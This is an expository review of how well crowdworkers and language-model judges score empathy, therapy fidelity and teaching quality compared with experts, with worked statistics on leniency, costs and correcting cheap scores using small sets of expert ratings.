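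Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communication* (2026) concludes that models judge almost as well as experts. That seems fair for most components, with some qualifications. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts, which contains less noise than one expert's score, so it is easier to match. A fourth expert compared with the same median would probably have done better than 0.58. The model's prompt also contained several pages of advice on empathic replies and three conversations with expert scores, while the human experts got a brief overview. In the supplementary results, the medians with the same style of prompt are lower, at 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. All three models still beat the crowd, and they date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may do better.

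The study is a weak test of averaging because its crowds were small. EPITOME had one crowdworker per conversation, Empathetic Dialogues two, and Lend an Ear a median of three. On Lend an Ear, the median agreement between crowd and experts was about 0.33. If one worker's reliability was 0.30, then by the formulas above an unlimited crowd would have raised this agreement to about 0.43, well short of the experts' average of 0.55. If one worker's reliability was only 0.15, agreement would have risen to 0.55. The real gains would probably be smaller, because kappa is not a correlation and is also lowered by leniency, which a larger crowd would not correct. Still, three workers per conversation are too few to fully support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that averaging does not close the gap.

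It can also be argued that the crowd was right and the experts wrong. For six components of Perceived Empathy, the recipients, who had described their problems, rated the replies themselves. Their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (a median of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues point out that the recipients mostly used the top of the scale, perhaps out of politeness, so they may agree with the crowd mainly because both rate generously. That could well be true, and comparing rank orders would help to settle it. But if the purpose is to find out whether the recipients felt understood, it is odd to dismiss their ratings, since only they know.

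### Screening, training and simpler questions

Screening removes careless workers, but attentive workers can be lenient too. White and colleagues dropped 17 of their 59 workers: eight who hadn't finished, eight who had used only one or two points of the scale, and one whose ratings lowered agreement with the others. The remaining workers were still more lenient than the advocates. Dropping people who disagree with the rest can also remove the only strict rater in a lenient group.

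Choosing workers for their personal qualities may reduce the number needed. When Moffit selected raters by criteria such as motivation and engagement, three did about as well as the three doctoral-level raters, whereas six were needed without selection. It is less clear that relevant background helps. In Olsen and colleagues' study, volunteers with some health care education gave scores slightly further from the expert surgeons' scores than those without it. A project could instead test workers on conversations that experts have already scored and keep those whose scores match. That should reduce the bias, but it requires expert scores and most of the work of certifying lay coders.

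Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic about training than their figures warrant. They say it did not close the gap with experts, because the EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, and still fell short on exploring feelings (0.51 against 0.76). But on the other two EPITOME components, a single trained worker agreed with the median expert better than pairs of experts agreed with each other (0.70 against 0.53 for warmth, and 0.37 against 0.29 for communicating understanding). Of the four frameworks, the crowd also did best overall on EPITOME, even though its ratings there were not averaged. EPITOME's three-point scale and different questions may account for some of this.

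Even after training, the EPITOME workers rated more generously than the experts. They saw a strong expression of understanding in 50% of the conversations, while the experts saw one in 20%. Longer instructions might help if workers read them, but Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that workers on short tasks tend not to.

Simpler questions help somewhat. The crowd did relatively well on whether the supporter explored feelings or encouraged the person to say more, which workers can judge largely by checking whether the supporter asked questions. But a question about a specific behaviour can still be hard. Lend an Ear asked whether the supporter used paraphrasing to show understanding, and the crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.14. A worker has to know what a paraphrase is and check it against what the other person wrote. It might work better to split the question, for example by asking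 first whether the reply repeats anything the person said and then whether it does so accurately.

### Confidentiality, length and cost

Patients tell therapists things they have told nobody else, and sending a recording to ten strangers is very different from letting one trained coder hear it under a confidentiality agreement. Tosti-Kharas and Conley advise removing so much detail that even someone who knew the writer's situation could not recognise them, and not using Mechanical Turk where this is impossible. They also say the people who supplied the texts should have consented to it. A few paragraphs about a career can be anonymised this thoroughly, but an hour about a marriage probably can't be without losing what a rater needs, and the patient's voice is itself identifying. Role plays with actors avoid the problem, which is one reason White and colleagues' method is practical.

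The shortness of the conversations is just as serious a limit. Median length in Kumar and colleagues' four collections ranged from 72 to 385 words. At about 130 words a minute, a 50-minute therapy session has about 6,500 words, about 17 times the highest median. None of these studies had crowdworkers score a complete therapy session, consultation or lesson.

Researchers usually handle long recordings by cutting them up, as Ketel and colleagues did. Tosti-Kharas and Conley warn that dividing a long passage can lose valuable context. Workers could still count open questions in a clip. But if a client mentions in the tenth minute that his father drank, ten workers who all hear only minutes 30 to 35 cannot know that the counsellor is still avoiding the subject.

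Having each crowdworker score the whole session removes most of the saving. If scoring takes an hour, ten crowdworkers need ten hours per session. The trained coder in the earlier calculation costs $40 per session for 100 sessions and $31 for 1,000, so the crowdworkers would cost less only if they earned under about $4 an hour for 100 sessions or $3.10 for 1,000. Tosti-Kharas and Conley's workers earned less than that, between $0.71 and $2.75 an hour, but some tasks went unfinished until the researchers raised the pay.

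## The case for language models scoring from a rubric

A language-model judge takes the transcript of a session and a scoring instrument, or rubric, and returns scores. The case for using one rests on the same premise as the case for lay coders, that a good manual contains most of what a rater needs to know. A model can work from the full manual every time and does not tire. It can process a whole hour of conversation, which none of the crowdworkers in the studies above did. A small model can also run on a clinic's own computers, so no stranger has to hear the patient. If the scores were good enough, the clinic could score every session instead of a sample.

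Models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about counselling and teaching, so they may have some of an expert's knowledge. But training on writing about sessions may not be enough. Hardy and Kim (2026) point out in *Knowledge without Wisdom* that privacy rules keep nearly all real classroom conversation off the internet, so models have had very little of it to learn from. The same is presumably true of therapy.

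Before these models, researchers automated scoring by training classifiers on hundreds or thousands of sessions that people had already coded. *Automated evaluation of psychotherapy skills using speech and language technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes running one such system on more than 5,000 recordings from a university counselling centre. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning for Assessment and Feedback* (Ahmadi, Noetel and colleagues, 2021) covered 52 studies and found that automated coding tended to work better with more data, with fewer and simpler codes, and for whole sessions rather than single utterances. A language-model judge can start scoring without any coded sessions, but people still have to code a few to check whether its scores are good.

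### From recording to score

The process starts with speech recognition software. Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, used it to transcribe 1,131 German therapy sessions. In 342 sessions that people had also transcribed by hand, the software got about 27% of the words wrong. The meaning mostly survived, with matching sentences having an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 is identical. But a high average doesn't rule out rare mistakes that matter, such as a missing "don't" in "I don't want to stop drinking".

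The software then has to work out who said what, so that the model doesn't attribute the client's insight to the counsellor. Separate microphones make this easy. Eberhardt and colleagues had only one microphone, so assistants picked out at least ten seconds of each person's voice for the software to match. In one of the training programmes that Hallmen and André studied, a microphone failure lost the separate audio tracks, and 16% of the segments were labelled with the wrong speaker. Correcting the labels raised the correlation between predicted and expert ratings in that programme from 0.40 to 0.49.

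Before scoring transcripts, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, used software to remove identifying details, and also cut filler words and short therapist remarks such as "Okay" and "Yeah". Flemotomos and colleagues' system gives the counsellor an error message instead of a score if the recording is too noisy or the two voices are too alike, a safeguard that later projects could copy.

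*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) prints a prompt for scoring "quality of feedback", a dimension of the CLASS classroom instrument. The prompt gives the model the role of rater, defines the dimension, provides example transcripts for the different scores, and specifies a whole-number score from 1 to 7.

The developer also chooses whether the model gives its score before or after its evidence. A model writes its answer in sequence, so reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it. If the evidence comes first, the model quotes the relevant passages and compares them with the criterion before giving a score. For an item on whether the therapist asked the client to foresee problems with the homework, the model might quote "What could get in the way on Thursday?", note that the question is about obstacles, and mark the item as met. A supervisor who doubts the score can check that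 line instead of listening to the whole session.

### Sixty yes-or-no questions about real therapy

Pillai and colleagues' October 2026 study is among the most demanding tests so far because it used full-length sessions with real patients. They had schizophrenia or another illness with psychosis, and their treatment was based on CBT. Two expert supervisors rated 30 transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, which has ten categories with six items each. An item counts as met if the therapist did what it describes or was right to leave it out. The supervisors' kappa was 0.71 on the ten sessions they both rated.

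The team tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and Gemma4-26B, three models that anyone can download. They varied how many items the model scored at once and whether it gave the score or the evidence first. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts (kappa) when it scored the most and the fewest items at once.

| Model | Score first, all 60 items | Score first, one category at a time | Evidence first, all 60 items | Evidence first, one category at a time |
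|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Giving evidence first and splitting the rubric each did little for Qwen on their own, but together they raised its kappa from 0.26 to 0.46. Gemma4-26B improved greatly when it gave evidence first, and splitting the rubric made no difference. Splitting made the smallest model slightly worse. The best setup therefore depends on the model, and a clinic would have to test its own.

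Gemma4-26B reached the study's highest kappa, 0.50, by scoring all 60 items together, giving evidence first, and then revising its answers after a second copy of the model had criticised them. But Pillai and colleagues adopted the Qwen configuration, which had a kappa of 0.46, because Qwen is smaller and its average score was closest to the experts'.

Both results are probably slightly too high. The team tried 45 configurations on the same 30 sessions, and luck usually raises the best score among that many. They also ran the adopted configuration three times, and its reported accuracy matches the best of the three runs. About 10% of the individual answers changed between runs. However, the models were small, chosen because they can run locally and keep patients' words private. A frontier model might well do better.

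The model's agreement with the experts varied widely by category. The correlation between their yes-or-no answers was 0.57 for social skills training and about 0.4 for agenda, homework and key thoughts. It was 0.11 for collaboration and 0.08 for guided discovery, which is barely better than guessing. The low figure for guided discovery is not very surprising, because that category depends on what a question is meant to achieve. But the correlation was also 0.08 for feedback, where one item is just whether the therapist invited comments on the previous session. A reader could not have predicted from the wording of the items which ones the model would get wrong.

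The strongest argument for expert raters is that they can tell whether skipping a step was a lapse or a good decision. The instrument has a separate code for steps the therapist was right to skip, but Pillai and colleagues merged it with the code for steps the therapist carried out, so their results don't show how well the model makes this distinction.

They also ran the adopted model on 102 sessions from another trial, in which one therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive conversation. The 57 CBT sessions scored higher than the 45 others on all five CBT skills, and the difference was statistically significant for all but guided discovery. In the first trial, scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 out of 6 in the first six weeks to 3.2 in the last two, when the treatment manual calls for it.

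These checks are useful but fairly easy to pass. Supportive conversation is not supposed to include homework, so a simple search for the word "homework" might tell many of the sessions apart. The comparison shows that the model can detect which treatment a patient received. That is enough to confirm that a trial's two treatments differed, but a training course needs much more to separate good CBT from mediocre CBT.

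The same system wrote feedback for the therapists, and three mental health experts rated the feedback 4.6 out of 5 for how easily a therapist could act on it. This rating doesn't show that the system's scores were accurate, because feedback can be easy to act on even when it is based on a wrong score.

Researchers can also compare a model's ratings with measures other than expert scores. Eberhardt and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rate how engaged patients were in therapy. Its ratings correlated at 0.41 with patients' own reports of their motivation and at −0.30 with later symptoms, so patients rated as more engaged tended to have fewer symptoms later. The team chose the scale's eight items partly because they related to measures like these, but the results held up on sessions not used to choose them. This is evidence that a model can extract something meaningful from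 an error-filled transcript. It is of little help in determining whether a model can judge therapists, because the model rated only patients.

### Which questions to ask the model

Hallmen and André's October 2026 study compared sets of questions. It used 195 simulated consultations from three training programmes at one German university: 57 about a tick bite, 53 with a parent hesitant about vaccination, and 85 between a trainee teacher and a parent. Most lasted seven to ten minutes. An expert had given each an overall rating from 1 to 5.

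The language models in this study read the transcript and rated particular qualities from 1 to 5, without access to any expert ratings. A simple statistical model, fitted to data from two of the programmes, then used those scores to predict the experts' overall rating in the third.

Gemma3-12B's predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.32 when the questions were generic ones about qualities such as empathy, clarity and structure. The correlation was 0.42 when the questions came from the instruments that medical experts use (for example, whether the student named the patient's feelings or paraphrased what the patient said). The two sets also differed in length and number of questions, so wording may not explain the whole gain. Quoting the instrument's description of each score level added only 0.004, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than close reading of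 the manual.

Combining four sets of ratings, two from Gemma3-12B and one each from Qwen3-14B and Granite4.1-30B, raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding measures of voice and facial expression raised it to 0.53. When Hallmen and André trained the same full system on the programme's own sessions instead of sessions from the other two programmes, the correlation was only 0.42.

The details suggest that the advantage of other programmes' data over a programme's own is smaller than it looks, and a real advantage would be surprising. The outside programmes supplied more sessions, but that explains only part of the gap, since the correlation was still 0.51 when the amount of training data was about equal. The method of comparison mattered more. When Hallmen and André tested both versions on the same small groups of sessions, the advantage fell from 0.11 to 0.07, and for the language models without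 the voice and face measures it almost disappeared (0.006). The safer conclusion is that a new programme with few rated sessions can borrow ratings from similar programmes and lose little. All three programmes belonged to one university, so it is unclear how similar the programmes need to be.

A correlation of 0.53 is modest, but it compares well with those for the actors who played the patients and for the students rating themselves. In the two medical programmes, the system's predictions correlated with the expert's rating at 0.49 and 0.52. The actors' ratings correlated with it at 0.33 and 0.47, and the students' self-ratings at about 0.3.

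### Scoring lessons

The results for lessons are weaker. In August 2025, Fong, Xiang and colleagues had GPT-5 score 71 transcripts from Hong Kong kindergartens on CLASS, after giving it the manual and 16 practice transcripts with human scores (*I Code or AI Code*, 2026). Its scores correlated with those of trained human raters at 0.41 for emotional support, 0.20 for instructional support and 0.12 for classroom organisation. Only the first was statistically significant.

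Yet the study also reports a weighted kappa of 0.68 between GPT-5 and the human raters, which Fong and colleagues describe as moderate agreement and acceptable by the usual standards for CLASS. Both results can be true because the kappa seems to combine all ten dimensions. The human raters nearly always gave a score close to 7 for the absence of hostility, but their average for developing concepts was 2.4. A rater who knew only the typical score for each dimension would agree fairly well with the humans on the combined scores without being able to tell one classroom from another.

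We can estimate the size of this effect from the averages and spreads in the paper. If the kappa weights disagreements by their square, as is common, a rule that gave every classroom the human average on each dimension would score about 0.82. That is higher than GPT-5's score, even though the rule contains no information about any particular classroom.

Pillai and colleagues' kappas also combine different items. Their adopted model's answers correlate with the experts' at 0.45 over all 60 items, but the average correlation within the ten categories is only 0.26. Combining items also raises the experts' own 0.71, so comparing the model with the experts is still reasonable. But neither figure measures how well a rater can tell a therapist who is good at guided discovery from one who is bad at it.

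*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026) reports the highest agreement in this literature, with ICCs of 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for CBT between Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the average of 16 human raters. This evidence has several weaknesses. The calculation treats every score on every criterion as a separate observation. The sessions were ten-exchange conversations between two AI systems, one of which had instructions to act as a novice, intermediate or expert therapist, so the differences in quality were large by design. Thirteen of the 16 raters were lay people recruited online, who needed only to speak English as a first language.

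The same study includes a harder test on 133 counselling transcripts already labelled high or low quality. The model classified 92% correctly. Since 110 of the transcripts were high quality, labelling every session high quality would have been correct for 83%. By the reported figures, the model labelled about five of the 23 low-quality sessions as high quality.

Using several models may not cancel out their mistakes the way using several crowdworkers can. In a March 2026 study, Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate American primary school maths lessons that trained experts had already scored from video. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts'. A model's scores for different aspects of teaching also rose and fell together more than the experts' did, much like the halo effect that Young and Beck noticed in human raters. Versions of the models that reason at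 length before answering did no better.

When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which all the models agreed, the ratings often became a worse match for how much pupils learned. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they can all be wrong in the same way about what good teaching is. Hallmen and André did get better results by combining models, but their statistical model was trained on expert ratings and could give more weight to the useful answers, which a plain vote cannot do.

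These studies all scored classroom lessons rather than one-to-one tutoring, which may be easier for a model to score because there are only two speakers and most of the work happens in words.

### Scores that barely vary

Some models give every session nearly the same score, as the crowd did with the oesophagus operations. *Psy-Chronicle* (Gou, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with two psychology graduates who had at least two years' relevant experience. The model and the graduates rated 100 artificial counselling sessions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, empathy, guidance and coherence. The average was 4.95 for GPT-4o and 4.74 for the graduates. The standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between sessions, was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for the graduates.

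GPT-4o rated four qualities in whole numbers, so an average of 4.95 means that the average session lost a fifth of a point in total. At least four in five sessions must have received full marks on everything. The model's scores still correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, because the few sessions it marked down tended to be ones the humans also rated lower. But its scores can't be used to rank the 80 or so sessions that received full marks.

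Hallmen and André's predictions were compressed too, with a standard deviation of 0.44 against 0.99 for the experts. The average prediction was 3.3 for sessions the experts rated 2 and 3.9 for those they rated 5. Here, though, most of the compression is expected, because a statistical model minimises its errors by keeping uncertain predictions close to the average. With a correlation of 0.53, the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 0.53 × 0.99, or 0.52, which is not far above the observed 0.44. Compression doesn't change the order of the sessions, so the scores can still help a supervisor decide whom to look at first, but a pass mark of 3 would pass almost everybody.

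Before paying for any expert ratings, a developer can screen out models that give nearly every session the same score. Hallmen and André ran each candidate model on 30 pilot sessions and rejected it if its scores had an average standard deviation below 0.35. GPT-4o would probably have failed that test on Gou's sessions. The test doesn't detect other faults, so a model that scored at random would pass.

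### Lenient and repeatable

Many models also give generous scores. The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. In June and July 2026 they had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 score 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, three times each. AI systems had played both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions, with eight to ten experts per session. The models and experts both used the four global measures of the MITI and an overall score, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

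All four models gave higher overall scores than the experts. Claude Opus 4.8 was closest, at 1.17 points too high on average, followed by Fable 5 at 1.37, GPT-5.5 at 1.53 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 1.93. These are very large errors on a five-point scale. The models' stated reasons often cited a respectful tone, clear structure and quick progress towards a plan as strengths, while the experts criticised shallow reflection and too much direction.

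The average scores for two versions of the AI counsellor show a more serious problem than constant leniency, which could be subtracted. Both versions used GPT-4-turbo, one with a minimal instruction and the other with a structured prompt that made it reflect twice before each question.

| Rater | Overall, minimal prompt | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, minimal prompt | Partnership, structured prompt |
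|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured version. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave the other one an overall score about half a point higher, and Opus 4.8 scored the two almost the same. A developer choosing between the two prompts by GPT-5.5's overall score would have picked the one the experts thought worse.

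On partnership, though, all four models agreed with the experts about which version was better, and Opus 4.8's scores were also very close to the experts'. This fits Hallmen and André's finding about specific questions. "How good was this session?" leaves the model to apply its own idea of quality, while a question about partnership specifies what to look for. A developer would probably get better results by combining several specific scores than by asking for an overall score.

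The study also shows why it is not enough for a model to give the same answer twice. The ICC between a model's repeated scores was at least 0.90 for partnership and between 0.51 and 0.82 for the overall score. Single experts agreed with one another far less, with ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on most measures. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and averaging several of its runs would not remove it, so these figures alone are not a reason to prefer the models.

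These results have several limitations. Each version of the counsellor had only six sessions, and the experts found the artificial clients stiff and overly compliant. The experts had no joint training in how to score, so their average is a reasonable standard mainly because there were so many of them. They hardly agreed at all (0.03) on how the counsellor handled the client's reasons against change, so their scores are not a safe basis for judging the models' errors on that measure. All three companies have since released newer models.

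Models are not always lenient, either. GPT-5 scored emotional support lower than Fong and colleagues' human raters did, averaging 4.7 against 5.5, and scored instructional support slightly higher. For the absence of hostility, the humans gave a perfect 7 to 63 of the 71 observations, while GPT-5 gave 51 of them a 6. A project therefore has to measure the error for its own model, instrument and sessions, and cannot use a correction for leniency from another study.

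### What the transcript leaves out

In all these studies the models worked mainly or entirely from text. A transcript can record that a client said "fine" without showing that she took six seconds to say it and that the counsellor waited. "That must have been hard" reads the same whether or not the speaker meant it. The instrument that Pillai and colleagues used includes a question about whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, which a model can only guess from the words. Removing every "Yeah" makes this slightly worse, since people use those small sounds to show that they are listening.

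Transcripts lose more in classrooms, because much of a teacher's work is silent. A teacher can stop two children fighting with a look, which a transcript doesn't record. This may be why GPT-5 did so poorly on classroom organisation. Fong and colleagues used transcripts because models could not reliably interpret classroom video in August 2025.

Hallmen and André gained strikingly little by adding voice and face measures, about 0.01, which could easily be chance. They suggest that very poor nonverbal behaviour also affects how the conversation goes, so some of it reaches the transcript anyway. For example, if a student sounds bored, the patient may give shorter answers. However, their measures were fairly crude, such as pitch and how often people smiled, and the experts' instruments are mostly about language. I would conclude only that such simple measures fail to capture tone, not that tone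 is unimportant.

Some of the timing is easy to restore. Eberhardt and colleagues' transcription software recorded when each stretch of speech began and ended, so a developer could add the length of each pause to the transcript. A project could then test on a few dozen sessions whether a model makes sensible use of a six-second silence.

### What a scored session costs

Running the model accounts for little of the cost of scoring. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a 50-minute session of 6,500 words comes to roughly 9,000 tokens. Scoring the ten categories of an instrument like Pillai and colleagues' one at a time means sending the transcript ten times, or about 90,000 tokens. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the session costs about 42 cents if the model writes 1,000 tokens each time. A model that writes ten times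 as much while reasoning would cost about $1.80.

The human work around the model costs more than running it. Fong and colleagues trained GPT-5 and scored all their transcripts in one night, but bilingual staff had first transcribed the recordings by hand. Even with automatic transcription, someone has to check the sound and the speaker labels. If that takes an assistant ten minutes at $25 an hour, it costs about $4.

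The expert check adds $6,000 if an expert who earns $80 an hour scores 50 sessions and takes an hour and a half on each. A project that uses lay coders should make the same check. The earlier estimates of $40 and $31 per session left out its cost, so the table adds it to both.

| Sessions scored | Model, cost per session | Trained lay coder, cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $65 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $11 | $37 |
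| 10,000 | $5 | $31 |

The model is cheaper at every project size, but for 100 sessions the expert check makes up more than 90% of its cost, so a better or cheaper model would hardly change the total. A certified coder who drifts can practise and retest, but if a company withdraws a model, the project has to repeat the expert check on the replacement before it can compare this year's sessions with last year's.

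## Correcting cheap scores with a small set of expert ratings

A project can combine cheap and expensive raters by having a language model or a team of students score every session and experts score a random sample of them. The project then uses the differences between the two sets of scores on that sample to correct the rest. This works because a rater who is always half a point too generous is nearly as useful as an accurate one, once the error is known. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes accepting that the model is biased and removing the bias statistically, as an alternative to building better judges.

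Whether the correction works depends on how stable the substitute's error is. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training and four language models rated single replies, not whole sessions, to 1,000 people describing mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The models' average error ranged from 0.14 points too low (o4-mini on informativeness) to 0.82 points too high (GPT-4o on empathy). A single correction for all seven qualities would therefore have been wrong for most of them.

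Subtracting the models' average error would remove most of the error on guidance and informativeness, because the models ranked the different writers of the replies much as the experts did (ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95 for consistency). It would help little on safety, where the average error was only 0.12 to 0.25 points but the models ranked the writers differently from the experts (ICCs of 0.26 to 0.69).

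### Shifting and rescaling

Suppose a group of clinics has 318 recorded sessions and an instrument that scores each session from 0 to 1 by the share of items the therapist met. A language model scores all 318, and experts score 30 chosen at random. On those 30, the experts' scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the model's average 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.75.

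The simplest correction is to subtract 0.06 from every model score, so that a session with 0.80 becomes 0.74. Rescaling also allows for the model's errors being larger at one end of the scale than at the other:

corrected score = expert average + slope × (model score − model average)

slope = correlation × (expert standard deviation / model standard deviation)

Here the slope is 0.75 × 0.12 / 0.10 = 0.9, and the session with 0.80 becomes 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.73. The two corrections hardly differ because the slope is close to 1. If the correlation were 0.50, the slope would be 0.6 and the corrected score 0.69. Chance contributes more to a weak model's high scores, so the formula moves them closer to the average.

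The most thorough test of these corrections comes from essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they performed about equally well by that measure. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Eleven of the 12 were too strict, whereas most of the models that have scored counselling were too lenient.

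Without correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error reduced this to 167 when that average was measured on ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 essays and 160 with 100. Rescaling with 100 essays reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse (178) because it fitted random variation in the sample.

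Very few human ratings therefore produced most of the possible gain, but the gain was limited. According to the paper, the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced a typical error of about 180 points. The uncorrected models did worse than that, and the best correction did only modestly better. The human scores also contained error, which no correction of the models could remove.

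Shifting every score by the same amount works poorly when the error depends on quality. In two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the models scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. In another set the pattern reversed. Chance error in the human scores can look like the first pattern, because a very low score is often too low by chance, and any second rater will tend to score the essay higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the models' scores with another rater's.

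### Estimating each rater's severity

Shifting works when a single lay coder or model has scored every session. But projects with several lay coders usually divide the sessions among them, so a therapist's average depends partly on who coded that therapist's sessions. Suppose coder A's sessions average 4.2 and coder B's average 3.6. A may be more lenient, or may have had better therapists. If both also scored the same ten sessions and A's scores there were 0.5 higher, leniency explains most of the gap.

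Many-facet Rasch models do this for any number of raters and items at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives the equation for people and language models rating summaries of texts. With a session in place of a summary, it is:

log odds of the next higher score = quality of the session − severity of the rater − difficulty of the item − threshold for that step

The odds compare two neighbouring scores, such as a 4 and a 3. The threshold accounts for some steps on the scale being harder to reach than others. If the session's quality is 1 and everything else is 0, the odds of a 4 over a 3 are about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of a 4 when the score is one of those two. A rater whose severity is 1 would be equally likely to give the same session a 4 or a 3.

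Once software has estimated these quantities, it can compute the score each session would have received from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses such "fair averages" for essays by language learners. This only works if the raters have sessions in common, directly or through other raters. If A and B share no sessions and no other raters link them, it is impossible to tell from their scores alone whether A is more lenient or rated better therapists.

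The weak point is the assumption that each rater's severity is fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models assume a rater is equally severe with everyone and that the order of rating makes no difference. A coder who is lenient only with warm therapists breaks the first assumption, and one who gets stricter over the summer breaks the second. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, so a poor fit is a warning about the ratings, not a reason to add terms. Others do add terms, as in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which lets each rater's severity vary with the classroom scenario the teacher was writing about.

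A severity model adds little to a simple shift when one language model scores every session. In Sunkavalli's study, every model scored every essay, and ranking the models by Rasch severity gave the same order as ranking them by average score. A severity model is more useful for teams of lay coders, who score only partly overlapping sets of sessions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Often nobody needs a corrected score for each session. A trial wants to know how closely its therapists followed the method on average, and a training programme wants to know whether this year's average is higher than last year's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to estimate such an average from many cheap scores and a few trusted ones, with an honest margin of error:

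corrected average = model's average on the unrated sessions + average of (expert score − model score) on the expert-rated sessions

Suppose the model in the invented example averages 0.70 on the 288 sessions that no expert has rated. The corrected average is 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.68) = 0.64. This is higher than the experts' average of 0.62 because the model scored the expert-rated sessions slightly lower (0.68) than the others (0.70), which suggests that the experts happened to get slightly weaker sessions.

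The margin of error depends mostly on how much the difference between expert and model varies from session to session. With the figures above, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.08, so

standard error = √(0.08² / 30 + 0.10² / 288) = 0.016

The experts' 30 scores alone give a standard error of 0.12 / √30 = 0.022 and a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.66. Using those scores to correct the model's reduces the standard error to 0.016 and narrows the interval to 0.61 to 0.67. Without the model, the experts would have to rate about 58 sessions to reach the same standard error.

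Using the model's 288 scores without correction would give a much narrower but wrong interval, 0.69 to 0.71. Scoring more sessions would narrow it further without moving it closer to 0.64.

Scores need correcting even when they agree well with expert ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which a biased model scored two groups that did not really differ. For scores on a rating scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement between the model and people was 0.80 to 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. When a model has little random error, even a small bias towards one group can produce a statistically significant difference.

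Pass/fail scores have the same problem. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the same rate of agreement can come with very different amounts of bias. If a model agrees with experts on 90% of sessions, its pass rate is ten percentage points too high when every disagreement is a session that only the model passed, and exactly right when the disagreements run equally in both directions.

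### How closely the model must track the experts

The gain shrinks quickly as the correlation between model and experts falls. At 0.50, the 30 expert ratings and 288 model scores are worth about 32 expert ratings. Below about 0.46, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the project would do better to use the expert ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's scores a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the model gets worse. The table shows the unweighted and weighted corrections for the invented example, using Arawjo's formula for the weighted one.

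| Correlation with experts | Standard deviation of the difference | 30 ratings are worth, plain correction | 30 ratings are worth, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 112 | 113 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 58 | 61 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 32 | 39 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 24 | 33 |

The weighted figures are slightly optimistic because a project has to estimate the best weight from the same 30 ratings. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not using the model if the squared correlation is below 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45).

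Real judges of therapy often fall between these limits. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between its language-model judge and human raters on the 11 skills of the CTRS, for conversations of ten turns. At that level, 30 expert ratings combined with the judge's scores would be about as informative as 42 expert ratings alone. Hallmen and André's full system, with a correlation of 0.53, would give a similar gain.

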